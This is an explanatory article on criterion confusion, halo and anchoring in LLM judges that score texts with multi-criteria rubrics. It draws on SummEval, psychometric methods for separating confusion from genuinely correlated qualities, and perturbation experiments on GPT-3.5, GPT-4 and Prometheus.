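# Criterion confusion and anchoring in LLM judges that score with multi-criteria rubrics

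## What is a multi-criteria rubric, and how can a judge misapply it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, and an LLM judge is one prompted or trained to score or compare texts. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list three uses for such judges: measuring how well another system performs, improving a model by supplying feedback or a training signal, and producing or labelling data. Much of their appeal is their low cost. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) estimates that human evaluation costs about 10 to 20 times as much as automatic evaluation.

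A rubric is the written list of criteria, with their scales, that a judge is told to apply. A criterion is one quality or requirement that gets its own score or verdict. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where an essay might get one mark for argument and another for spelling. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, the criteria should be written in natural language, organised by explicit relationships, and divided into mutually independent units that an evaluator can each check independently and reproducibly.

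Mutual independence is probably the hardest of these to secure. Even when the criteria don't overlap, two errors can make their scores depend on each other. In criterion confusion, the judge lets a property of the text that belongs only to one criterion affect the score for another. In anchoring, the judge moves a score toward one that it has already given or that appears in the prompt.

### What goes in and what comes out

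A judge receives a description of the task, the text to be judged, one or more criteria, a scale, and sometimes a source document or reference answer. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) uses a typical prompt for scoring summaries. The prompt gives the model the role of a writing editor's evaluator, names and defines a quality, lists relevant considerations, sets a scale from 1 to 10, and supplies the article and the summary. The model must answer with an integer, then a rationale. Other judges return a label or a ranking, or add suggestions for improving the text.

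Many recent rubrics use yes/no criteria in place of graded scales, and a weighted sum then turns the verdicts into one number. For a request *x*, a response *y* and criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) writes the score as

s(x, y) = w₁·v(x, y, c₁) + … + wₖ·v(x, y, cₖ)

where *v* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Existing judges typically make all the weights equal, as *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for this kind of evaluation, also allows negative weights, which subtract penalties. Developers use the total to rank candidate responses, or as a reward in training.

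Adding up the verdicts makes sense only if the judge decides each one separately. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a response fails exactly one, it should score 0.9. If the judge also fails it on a second criterion for the same fault, the response scores 0.8, and someone who sees only the total cannot tell that the judge counted one fault twice.

A judge can score every criterion in one model call (joint scoring) or use a separate call for each (separate scoring). The four-criterion prompt in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* puts all the definitions before the article and the summary, whereas *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) uses four prompts for the same four criteria, each with one definition and one request for a rating. Separate scoring takes more calls. *Autorubric* makes one call per judge per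 criterion, so scoring a single response with three judges and ten criteria takes thirty calls.

A developer can also ask for a single overall score instead of a score for each part. *Autorubric* calls this kind of rubric holistic, and one with separately scored criteria analytic. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses "holistic" for joint scoring, in which the judge reads the whole rubric at once but still returns one verdict per criterion. That study ran its judges with both joint and separate scoring. It kept separate scoring as its main mode, following earlier work that recommends it as a protection against halo (discussed below).

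### SummEval

Several of the experiments on these errors use the same dataset. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles, collected the summaries that 16 models had written of each, and had three experts and five crowd workers rate every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together: whether the summary builds from one to the next or is a heap of related information.
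- Consistency is factual agreement with the source article. It is what other rubrics call accuracy.
- Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting.
- Relevance is the selection of important content, with penalties for redundancy and excess.

The experts could tell fluency and consistency apart. One summary in the collection, about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, reads well sentence by sentence but gets facts wrong. The experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both. Another summary of the same story had its facts right but repeated words and phrases. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues suggested that the overall quality of a summary had biased the crowd workers' scores on the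 individual criteria. Crowd and expert scores were almost uncorrelated, which is a good reason to compare LLM judges with the experts.

Even the expert scores are an imperfect reference. Agreement among the three experts, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. But in the second round, they reviewed scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and they could see what the others had given. Fabbri and colleagues conceded that this might shift scores toward the first-round average, so some of the improvement may be anchoring. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, kept only coherence and consistency because, in earlier trials with the same four criteria, annotators had struggled to tell them apart and their agreement was close to zero.

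Researchers who test LLM judges on SummEval also tend to alter the task. Chehbouni and colleagues found that, of three papers that asked judges to rate fluency, one used the original definition, one wrote its own and one gave none. The scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100. Two results reported on SummEval may therefore come from rather different instructions.

### One summary, scored well and badly

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council voted seven to four to close the Mill Street library, and a judge has to grade this summary: "By seven votes to four, the town council has decided to keep the Mill Street library open." The rubric has two criteria, each scored from 1 to 5: accuracy (whether the summary agrees with the article) and fluency (whether its sentences are grammatical and well written). Correct scores would be roughly 2 for accuracy, since the count is right but the outcome is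 wrong, and 5 for fluency.

Now suppose the judge returns 2 and 3. Nothing in the grammar or wording explains the 3. If the judge would have given a 5 to the same sentence with "close the Mill Street library" at the end, then the factual error has lowered the fluency score. This is criterion confusion, and its definition depends on that comparison between two versions of the text. Low scores on both criteria are not enough to establish it, because some qualities do go together in real texts, and telling the two cases apart takes further tests. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, saw signs of confusion in the written analyses of GPT-3.5, a model of that period, which included assessments of other qualities when the prompt asked about fluency alone.

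Halo is the form of confusion in which one overall impression moves the scores on all criteria together. A judge with halo might consider the library summary middling overall and give it a 3 for both accuracy and fluency. The accuracy score is then too high, the fluency score is too low, and the two scores carry the same information. The crowd workers' pair of 3.4s for the palace guard looks much like this. Confusion can also affect only one score, as in the previous case, where accuracy affected the fluency score but the accuracy score was still correct.

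A judge can anchor on its own earlier score because of how a language model writes. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and picks one. So when a judge in joint scoring has written a 2 for accuracy, the 2 is part of the input from which it computes the fluency score. If the 2 lowers the fluency score to 3, the 2 is an anchor. If the judge scores fluency first instead, it writes 5 for fluency and then perhaps 4 for accuracy.

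One score can legitimately influence another when the two qualities tend to occur together, because each score is then evidence about the other. Stureborg and colleagues accept that the effect they observed in GPT-4 was partly valid for this reason. They call it anchoring because the later scores followed the earlier ones far more closely than human scores do, and they find it unsurprising in a system that generates text in this way.

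An anchor can also come from outside. Suppose the developer pastes an earlier reviewer's verdict, "accuracy: 5", into the prompt, and the judge returns 4 for accuracy and 5 for fluency. Here the anchor distorts the score for the same criterion it refers to. Because the number is in the prompt, this can also happen when the judge scores each criterion separately.

| What happens | Accuracy | Fluency |
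|---|---|---|
| Correct scoring | 2 | 5 |
| Criterion confusion: the factual error lowers fluency | 2 | 3 |
| Halo: a middling overall impression sets both | 3 | 3 |
| Anchoring on the judge's own score, accuracy first | 2 | 3 |
| Anchoring on the judge's own score, fluency first | 4 | 5 |
| Anchoring on a displayed accuracy score of 5 | 4 | 5 |

Different errors can produce the same scores, so an experimenter has to change one thing at a time to find the cause. If the experimenter changes the earlier score and keeps the text fixed, the earlier score caused any change in the later one. The experimenter can also keep the earlier score fixed and change only the fact in the summary. Any change in the fluency score is then criterion confusion that did not come through the earlier score.

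These errors can also combine. In joint scoring, anchoring can lead to criterion confusion because the factual error lowers the accuracy score, which then lowers the fluency score. Halo may also distort the first score, which then anchors the rest, and a score displayed in the prompt can add further bias. Scoring each criterion separately, with no scores in the prompt, removes the anchors. It does not rule out confusion or halo, because the judge still receives the whole text, including the factual error. If the judge writes an analysis before its score, any remark about the error also becomes input to the fluency score, as an earlier score would. A single overall score avoids contamination between scores, but it does not distinguish a fluent but false text from an accurate but clumsy one.

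### Where the names come from

Both names come from research on people, and much of the evidence, for people and LLMs alike, consists of correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual coefficient, Pearson's *r*, is 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Kendall's τ, for example, is the share of text pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four summaries make six pairs; if the two sets agree on five and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A constant error changes neither measure, so a judge that scores every summary one point below the experts still correlates perfectly with them.

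The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied army officers' ratings of their men. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports his figures for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets. Intelligence correlated .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Other officers' ratings showed the same effect, and Thorndike (1920) objected that the correlations were "too high and too even". For three of these raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. Saal (1980) describes what Thorndike meant by halo as a rater's tendency to think of a person as "generally good or generally inferior".

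Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In a second experiment, the anchor came from the subjects' own work. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product, and those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 gave higher answers than those who saw the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because both groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. The first experiment corresponds roughly to an anchor shown to the judge, and the second to the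 judge's own earlier score.

The human and LLM effects correspond in their pattern of inputs and outputs. Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from a value and move too little away from it. A language model might produce the same pattern without this process, for instance because low scores follow low scores in the reviews in its training data. Those reviews could also lead it to give correlated criterion scores without forming an overall impression. Similar scores alone cannot show whether the model works this way or as people do. We therefore can't assume that findings about the human effects, including which remedies fail on people, hold for LLM judges without testing the judges themselves.

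## How can confusion be told apart from criteria that really go together?

Psychology has a second definition of halo, a correlation between independent attributes, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) attributes to Cooper (1981). This is easier to apply than defining halo as an overall impression, because anyone with a table of scores can compute a correlation. But it requires the attributes to be independent, and accuracy and fluency in real summaries usually aren't. A system that gets its facts right probably writes decent sentences too, so even a perfect judge would give correlated scores.

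### Two explanations for one correlation

Suppose accuracy and fluency each have a variance of 1 across a set of summaries (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and their correlation is ρ. The judge gets both qualities right, but it also adds one overall impression of the summary to both scores. This impression has variance *v* and is independent of accuracy and fluency. It might come from the summary's length, say. Each score now has variance 1 + *v*. The covariance of the two scores, an unscaled measure of how far they vary together, is ρ + *v*, because they have the whole impression in common. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation that an observer would see:

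r = (ρ + v) / (1 + v)

The correlation between the two scores is 0.65 when ρ = 0.3 and *v* = 1, and also when ρ = 0.65 and *v* = 0. So a judge with a strong halo and a judge with none can produce the same correlation. Any ρ below 0.65 can produce it for some value of *v*. If the two qualities were unrelated, the impression would need a variance of about 1.86. Direct confusion between the criteria can also produce a correlation of 0.65, for example if ρ is 0.3 and the judge adds 0.23 of each quality to the score for the other.

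Thorndike relied only on common sense when he judged it unreasonable that ratings of a teacher's intelligence and voice quality should correlate at .63. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, replied that a high correlation might come from real similarity between the traits or from how they were measured.

### Human scores as a yardstick

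A comparison with people seems to offer a way out. If the judge's accuracy and fluency scores correlate more strongly than human scores do, perhaps the excess is halo. The trouble is random error. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, define reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that true scores explain. If the random errors in two scores are independent, then

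observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose accuracy and fluency truly correlate at 0.8. If human raters have a reliability of 0.5 on both criteria, their scores will correlate at 0.4, while the scores of a judge with a reliability of 0.95 will correlate at 0.76. The judge's correlation is nearly double the human one because its scores are more reliable, even though it isn't confusing the criteria.

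Dividing by the square root undoes this, provided the reliabilities are comparable, which they often aren't. An experimenter might estimate human reliability from the agreement between different people, and a judge's from repeated calls to the same model. Every difference of opinion between people then counts as error, but a mistake that the model repeats does not. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 LLM judges on student essays, found that the cheaper models had a self-consistency of 0.90 to 1.00 at a sampling temperature of 0. That setting removes nearly all the randomness from a model's output, so the consistency is very little evidence that the scores were right.

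Human raters also show halo effects, as the crowd workers on SummEval probably did. Even the ratings from SummEval's three experts are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues estimated that the underlying coherence and relevance scores correlated at .86, after allowing for error in the individual ratings. They took this as a sign of problems in the rating process, since the two criteria have distinct definitions. They may be correct, but a system that picks out the important content may also arrange it well, in which case the experts were right to rate the two similarly.

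### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For LLM judges, the traits are criteria and the methods are different raters or judges. Xiao and colleagues built such a table for SummEval, with the experts as one method and G-Eval as another. G-Eval is a 2023 technique that adds generated reasoning steps to the judge's prompt. The excerpt below, for G-Eval with GPT-4, shows Kendall's τ, with reliabilities in brackets.

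| | Experts: coherence | Experts: fluency | GPT-4: coherence | GPT-4: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: coherence | (.98) | .46 | .65 | .65 |
| Experts: fluency | | (.97) | .75 | .60 |
| GPT-4: coherence | | | (.98) | .71 |
| GPT-4: fluency | | | | (.97) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Different methods should agree on the same trait. The experts and GPT-4 do, moderately, at .65 for coherence and .60 for fluency.
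2. This agreement should exceed the correlations between different traits across methods. It doesn't. GPT-4's coherence score follows the experts' fluency score (.75) more closely than their coherence score (.65).
3. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits within one method. GPT-4 fails here too, because its own coherence and fluency scores correlate at .71.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same throughout the table. This takes at least three traits. Across all four SummEval criteria, coherence and relevance are the closest pair for both the experts and GPT-4. But consistency and fluency are the third-closest pair for the experts and the least close for GPT-4.

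Consistency does better than coherence or fluency. Expert and GPT-4 scores for consistency correlate at .72, slightly higher than any correlation between consistency and another criterion. The next highest is .71, between GPT-4's consistency and relevance scores.

The table also hints at the type of error. According to Campbell and Fiske, if a method adds something of its own to every score, different traits will correlate more strongly within that method than across methods. Kelley and Krey's 1934 data are an extreme case. Schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at .63 to .78, but with a word-association test of the same traits at only .10 to .16. GPT-4's coherence and fluency scores, by contrast, correlate at .71 with each other and at .65 and .75 with the experts' scores for the other criterion. GPT-4's coherence score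 therefore seems more likely to have picked up something the experts count as fluency than to reflect an impression peculiar to GPT-4.

All of this assumes that the methods make their errors independently. The SummEval experts could see each other's scores in the second round, so they aren't quite three separate methods. Two LLM judges with similar training data may also form the same impression of a text. That shared impression would raise the correlations between the judges as well, and the table would look as it does when the traits themselves correlate. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could perhaps hope only for relative validity in practice, meaning that scores for one trait have something in common beyond what the methods share.

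The requirements also have statistical weaknesses. They compare observed correlations, which mix real relations with measurement error, and they include no significance tests. Statisticians have built models that estimate trait and method effects separately, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the most faithful of these models often fails to reach a solution, even on simulated data designed to suit it. They suggest first using several indicators of each trait under each method to estimate correlations corrected for measurement error, then applying Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to those correlations. For an LLM judge, this would mean asking several questions about each criterion.

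### Ratios, alpha and factors

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio also uses several items per criterion, but needs only one judge. It is the average correlation between items for different criteria, divided by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each criterion. In the reliability example, the ratio is 0.4/0.5 for the human raters and 0.76/0.95 for the judge. Both equal 0.8, the true correlation. So the ratio corrects for random error, provided that the items for a criterion measure it about equally well, but it does not remove the effect of a shared impression. With ρ = 0.3, *v* = 1 and no random error, the ratio is 0.65, the same as for an unconfused judge scoring texts on which the true correlation between the criteria is 0.65.

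In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied this ratio to a benchmark on which LLM judges compare models' answers on five criteria, using the benchmark's questions as the items. They treated high ratios as evidence of poor discriminant validity, which is the degree to which measures of different things give different results. However, a stronger model may well give answers that are both more correct and more complete, and the ratio does not account for this.

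They also used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of *n* items varies together:

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. Xiao and colleagues explain that alpha is a lower bound on the reliability of the total. But this bound holds only if the items' errors are independent, because a shared error raises alpha just as real consistency does. If accuracy and fluency are two items with ρ = 0.3, alpha is 0.46 without halo. Adding an impression with *v* = 1 raises it to 0.79, so the worse judge looks more reliable.

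Alpha also depends heavily on the texts being scored. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu assembled the answers from known elements, so the correct verdicts were certain. The version of alpha for yes/no items was 0.5223 for the judge, which got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The close match between the two figures for the real judge and the correct verdicts was partly luck. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered alpha to about 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to fall in the same answers, which raised it again.

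Zhu recommends computing any such statistic on the correct verdicts as well as the judge's. An experimenter who has the correct verdicts can also correlate the judge's errors across criteria. In the opening example, the judge with halo makes identical errors on both criteria, and the judge without halo makes none. In Zhu's data, errors on different checklist items correlated at 0.063 on average. Even this small correlation isn't clear evidence of confusion, because three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, and some questions may have been harder to mark.

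Factor analysis models the correlations among many scores using a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. It treats each score as a weighted sum of the factors, with weights called loadings, plus a remainder specific to that score. In exploratory factor analysis, every score may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero and tests whether the model still fits. If four criteria all correlate at 0.65, a single factor with loadings of about 0.81 explains the correlations completely. That factor could be the judge's overall impression or the general quality of the texts, and factor analysis can't distinguish between them.

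A model with a separate factor for each criterion can fit ratings well even when there is a halo effect. Xiao and colleagues found that four factors, one per criterion, fitted the SummEval experts' ratings well. The same model produced the correlation of .86 between coherence and relevance. It had no term for an individual expert's impression of a summary, so any halo effect would have shown up in the correlations between factors.

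### Residual halo

A many-facet Rasch model tries to remove the legitimate sources of correlation before looking for halo. For each pair of neighbouring points on the scale, it models the odds that a judge gives the higher score *k* rather than *k* − 1:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = text quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − thresholdₖ

The threshold allows some steps on the scale to be harder to reach than others. Sunkavalli's version also has a term for repeated runs. The fitted model gives an expected score for every combination of text, judge and criterion. The standardised residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the expected spread. Residual halo is the average correlation between one judge's residuals on different criteria. Suppose the expected score is 4 for both accuracy and fluency, and the judge gives both a 5. If the judge's scores on the two criteria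 keep differing from the expected scores in the same direction, residual halo is positive.

The model's weakness is that it treats text quality as a single number. Essays can be strong in grammar and spelling but weak in argument, so the residuals for grammar and spelling will correlate even if the judge is perfect. Conversely, if all the judges share a mistaken impression of an essay, the model will count it as part of the essay's quality, and it won't appear in the residuals. With only one judge, the model can't separate an overall impression from quality.

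The result also depends on whose scores go into the model. When Sunkavalli fitted it to the human raters' scores alone, their residual halo was .00 to .26. When the LLM judges' scores were added, the same human raters' residual halo was .36 to .59, presumably because the quality estimates followed the LLM judges more closely. Sunkavalli concluded that halo figures from studies with different instruments or calibrations cannot be compared, including those in the audit's own pre-registered test.

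### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments get around the unknown ρ. If an experimenter damages only the accuracy of a summary, fluency stays the same, however closely the two go together in ordinary texts. Any change in the fluency score is then spillover. Here are invented average changes for a set of good summaries, each edited in two ways:

| Edit | Accuracy score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
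| Add a factual error | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Add grammatical errors | −0.1 | −2.0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains the intended effects. If these were near zero, the judge would be missing the faults, and small values in the other two cells would not show that it keeps the criteria separate. Those two cells contain the spillover. A factual error lowers the fluency score by 0.6, or 30% of its effect on accuracy, while grammatical errors lower the accuracy score by only 5% of their effect on fluency. In this example, the confusion therefore runs almost entirely from accuracy to fluency, a direction that a correlation could not show. If the judge scored from an overall impression that weighed both faults, all four cells would have substantial values.

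Whether a difference of −0.1 is meaningful depends on the noise. If the scores from repeated calls have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The standard error of the average difference is at least 0.22 with ten pairs of summaries and 0.07 with 100, so −0.1 could easily be chance even with 100 pairs. A control edit that rewords the summary without harming it is also useful, since the judge may react to any change. Somebody should check that each edit changes only what it is meant to change, because a clumsy factual substitution can damage the sentence as well. Scoring the two criteria in separate calls would rule out anchoring on the accuracy score.

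The matrix would miss the impression in the opening example. That impression was independent of accuracy and fluency, so editing either quality would not change it, and the spillover would be zero despite *v* = 1. To find an impression like this, the experimenter has to vary its source. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) did this for business models by adding a sentence to an otherwise fixed prompt, stating that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business model. The endorsements shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. The unknown name is a good control because it separates the effect of fame from the effect of an extra sentence. But a well-known investor's backing is arguably some evidence about a business, so not all of that shift is necessarily an error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses a similar design,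 in which the LLM rates one attribute of an asset on a seven-point scale, with or without a positive or negative description of another attribute that is meant to be independent.

Another approach is to keep the text fixed and change the criterion. The two SummEval summaries about the palace guard suit this test because they have opposite faults. Experts scored one summary 2.7 points higher on fluency than on consistency and the other 3.3 points lower, a contrast of 6.0 points. The contrast in the crowd workers' scores is only 0.4. A judge that ignored the named criterion would have a contrast of zero. If a judge is equally harsher on consistency for both texts, the harshness cancels out and doesn't affect the contrast. The test doesn't work with texts that deserve the same score on both criteria.

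An experimenter can measure anchoring by showing the judge a random score, which has no connection with the text. Real earlier scores are unsuitable because a good summary tends to get a high score from both the earlier reviewer and the judge, whether or not the judge used the reviewer's score. If the judge's average fluency score is 3.8 when the prompt shows an accuracy score of 1 and 4.4 when it shows a 5, the effect is 0.6 over four points, or 0.15 points per point displayed. Including some prompts without a score shows whether high and low anchors have equally large effects. This method measures the size of the effect, but not how much of it was legitimate.

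### Criteria that overlap by definition

For some rubrics, the ideal spillover is not zero, as assumed so far, because their criteria overlap by definition. In SummEval's instructions, which Chehbouni and colleagues reproduce, fluency includes whether sentences are "well-written and grammatically correct". If a rubric uses that definition and also has a separate criterion for grammaticality, a grammatical error should lower both scores, so the drop in fluency is not criterion confusion.

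The overlap only goes one way, though, and this makes a test possible. "The town council have decide to keep the library open" is ungrammatical, so both scores should fall. "The keeping open of the library is a thing on which the council has decided" is grammatical but clumsy, so only fluency should fall. An experimenter can write down the expected pattern before running the judge:

| Edit | Grammaticality score | Fluency score |
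|---|---|---|
| Add a grammatical error | falls | falls |
| Make the wording clumsy | no change | falls |

If clumsy wording lowers the grammaticality score, the judge has confused the criteria. The effect of a grammatical error on fluency (the top right cell) is harder to assess, because fluency should fall but the definition doesn't say how far. A two-point drop could be entirely correct or partly a halo effect. Experts' scores for the same edited texts would give a rough standard, though with all the problems of human scores described above. A rubric that stated how many points to deduct from fluency for a grammatical error would give a better one.

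Whether a lower score reflects confusion also depends on the rubric's wording. Another fluency prompt that Chehbouni and colleagues collected covers spelling, punctuation and word choice as well as grammar, so a misspelling should lower fluency under that prompt. If a rubric limited fluency to how smoothly the sentences read and had a separate criterion for spelling, the same drop might be confusion. If two criteria both cover grammar, even a perfect judge will count one grammatical error twice in the total. Replacing the judge won't fix this, because the rubric causes it.

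## When one quality is damaged, do judges lower the right score?

When one quality was damaged, judges from 2023 often did not lower the right score. The fullest test comes from Hu and colleagues, who damaged 1,000 texts in 18 ways and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus score the results. Prometheus is an open model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 evaluations that GPT-4 generated. All three models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how current models perform, but later experiments have mostly been narrower.

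In SummEval, GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the same one, as with fluency and relevance. GPT-3.5's scores on the four criteria also correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' scores did. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts (an average correlation of 0.63, against 0.52), yet its confusion looked worse. Correlations can't distinguish confusion from real links between the qualities, so Hu and colleagues edited the texts instead.

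### Eleven criteria and eighteen kinds of damage

They read about 300 papers to see which criteria researchers use, then arranged the 11 most common in a tree:

- Overall quality
  - Readability
    - Fluency, which includes grammaticality
    - Coherence
    - Simplicity
  - Adequacy (whether the text contains the required information and nothing else)
    - Informativeness
    - Faithfulness, which includes non-contradiction and non-hallucination (adding nothing that the source cannot confirm)

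The tree accounts for criteria that overlap by definition. A grammatical error should lower the scores for grammaticality and everything above it in the tree, namely fluency, readability and overall quality, but should not change the other seven scores.

Each of the 18 edits, or perturbations, targets one criterion. One of the original texts summarises a chat. Josh wants a tablet but doesn't know which brand to choose. Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper. Josh will call him after work to talk about it. These are five of the edits:

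- Spelling mistakes: Josh "wantts" a tablet and will talk to Brian about a "cheapr" one.
- Sentence exchange: the summary opens with the phone call "to talk about it", before there is anything for "it" to refer to.
- Sentence deletion: the phone call disappears.
- Complement: Brian acquires "extensive experience in tech gadget reviews", which the chat never mentions.
- Conflicting fact: Josh roughly knows which brand he wants, Brian recommends Apple and warns him off Samsung, and the call will happen at once.

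The last version is false from beginning to end, but its grammar is perfect, so its grammaticality score should match the original's.

The results form a larger version of the matrix in the previous section, with 198 average score drops, one for each combination of 18 edits and 11 criteria. Hu and colleagues sorted these combinations into two sets. In the first, the edit damages the criterion itself or something below it in the tree, so the score should drop a lot. In the second, the score should stay the same, and any change is spillover.

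The 1,000 texts were news summaries, chat summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. To ensure that the originals had some quality to damage, GPT-4 wrote or improved all of them except the chat summaries, which people had written. GPT-3.5 scored the originals at around 5 out of 5 on every criterion. Each time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the source, the text and one criterion, and had to write a short analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 5. Because they scored each criterion separately, they could not anchor on a score for an earlier criterion.

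### What GPT-3.5 missed, and what spilled over

Here are some of the drops for GPT-3.5, using detailed definitions of the criteria. Bold marks the ones that should be large.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | Informativeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Word exchange | **3.36** | **2.97** | 1.74 | 1.54 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
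| Sentence exchange | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.04 | **0.80** | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sentence deletion | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | **0.11** | 0.05 |
| Complement | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.23 | **1.01** |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.52 | **3.49** |

GPT-3.5's scores for coherence and informativeness hardly changed when those qualities were damaged. None of the five edits aimed at these criteria lowered the matching score by more than 0.16. Repetition lowered the fluency score by only 0.20 points, although the definition of fluency mentioned duplication. The human annotators tended to overlook repetition too.

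Conflicting facts produced the worst spillover. They lowered non-contradiction by 3.68 points, as they should, but they also lowered grammaticality by 2.78, or 76% as much. A grammatical text that started near 5 therefore ended up with a little over 2. The 2.52-point drop in informativeness is less clearly an error, because its detailed definition includes whether the text "correctly covers" the required content.

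Language errors affected scores on other criteria less. Spelling mistakes lowered faithfulness scores 19% as much as they lowered grammaticality scores. They had a larger effect on coherence and simplicity, which are closer to grammaticality in the tree. Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 struggled to ignore grammatical errors but could still tell the criteria apart to some extent.

Some factual faults lowered grammaticality less than a conflicting fact did. Complements lowered non-hallucination by 2.17 but grammaticality by only 0.41. Negating a single statement lowered non-contradiction by 0.61 and grammaticality by 0.22. So GPT-3.5 seems to have overreacted specifically to direct contradictions of the source, and mostly to severe ones.

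GPT-4, which scored only a fifth of the texts, reacted more strongly to the damage. Deleting a sentence lowered its overall score by 0.77, against 0.10 for GPT-3.5, and a negation lowered it by 1.93, against 0.31. But GPT-4 also lowered scores that should not have changed by more than GPT-3.5 did, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Perhaps a judge that reacts more strongly to a fault also lowers its other scores more. Prometheus did worst on both sets and barely distinguished the criteria. Hu and colleagues suspected that its small size and its training data from GPT-4 were to blame.

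### Did each edit damage only one quality?

GPT-4 produced 14 of the 18 kinds of edit, using instructions and ten hand-written examples for each kind. Some edits probably harmed several qualities at once. Word exchange turns "buy a tablet and" into "buy a and tablet", and a reader who can't follow a sentence may reasonably doubt its coherence. Complements make sentences longer, which might justify part of the 1.10-point drop in simplicity.

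Hu and colleagues inspected a sample of the edits and recruited 40 annotators, who saw the original and edited text side by side and said which was better on a given criterion, if either. With the detailed definitions, the annotators' pooled answers matched the tree in 94.4% of the 198 combinations. In one of the disputed combinations, the annotators thought that contradicting the source also harmed non-hallucination, which the tree had not predicted. Hu and colleagues left the disputed combinations out of both sets.

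This check is weaker than the 94.4% figure makes it seem. It covered only four of the 1,000 source texts, one from each dataset. The tree predicts no effect in 136 of the 198 combinations, so annotators who never noticed any difference would have matched it 69% of the time. The annotators also gave only the direction of a difference, so a slight loss of fluency would have counted the same as a severe one.

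The annotators also had an easier task than the judge. They saw two versions of a summary side by side, which makes a moved sentence easy to spot. The judge saw one version at a time, and a summary with its sentences in a slightly worse order doesn't obviously deserve less than a 5. So the annotators' answers show that the edits damaged coherence, but not that GPT-3.5 should have taken off a whole point.

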